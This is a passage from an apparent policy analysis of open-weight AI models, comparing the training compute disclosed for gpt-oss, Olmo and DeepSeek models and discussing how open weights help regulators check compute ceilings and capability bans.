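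OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, which did not compete with its best product, the closed GPT-5. OpenAI's disclosures about gpt-oss were harder to use than DeepSeek's. It reported 2.1 million chip hours for the larger version, which at 40% utilisation would give 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as V3. But the model has only 5.1 billion active parameters, so pretraining would have needed almost 100 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times DeepSeek's figure for V4. The chips probably spent much of the time on post-training or running below 40% utilisation, and outsiders cannot tell how much because OpenAI gave no exact token count.

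The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, discloses much more about its Olmo models than any of these companies do about theirs. It publishes the training data, the code and copies of the model from different stages of training, so outsiders can examine the data and repeat parts of the work. Training Olmo 3 32B took roughly 10^24 FLOP, about a third of V3's total. The institute builds its models for researchers to study and doesn't depend on selling them.

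A developer's business therefore explains its openness better than its country does. Country still matters indirectly, because export controls have left Chinese companies short of chips and given them more reason to share.

### What a model a few months behind reveals

DeepSeek's estimate of a three-to-six-month lag fits Epoch AI's figure of about four months for open models in general. Both measure the lag behind released closed models. By October 2026, Anthropic had finished training several models that it had not released, so the gap to the most capable systems is longer.

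Within those limits, open models are the best public guide to what current methods can do. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash's base model outperformed the base model of V3.2, an updated version of V3, on most tests. By the rule, V4-Flash took about a quarter less compute than V3. Closed developers rarely publish enough for anyone to measure such a gain. A regulator could use figures like these to decide how often to lower a compute ceiling.

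Open models also show roughly how little compute a developer needs to come close to the frontier. Training V4-Pro took about 10^25 FLOP, so a closed company could presumably have built something similar with the same amount. Outsiders cannot conclude that it did, because closed companies have many more chips and may use different methods. If DeepSeek learned from Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, that figure leaves out some of the work that made V4 possible.

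The short lag leaves little time to respond to danger. If a closed model gained a banned ability in January, a downloadable one might have it by May. Outsiders could then test the downloadable model and prove that its developer had broken the ban. But while a closed developer can block a user or repair a faulty safeguard for everyone at once, DeepSeek can publish a safer version of R1 but cannot take back the copies people already have. If the ban were on helping people make weapons, releasing the weights could expose a violation early but also cause the harm the ban was meant to prevent. Checking a compute ceiling carries less of this risk, since a developer could publish its parameter and token counts without releasing the weights.

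Open weights also show only what a company has chosen to release. DeepSeek or Moonshot AI could train a larger model for its own use, and the files on Hugging Face would not reveal it. When Moonshot launched K3, it disclosed that an early version had done most of the team's kernel optimisation (making the programs that run on the chips faster). This is a modest form of AI improving AI, and the public learned of it only after the work was over.
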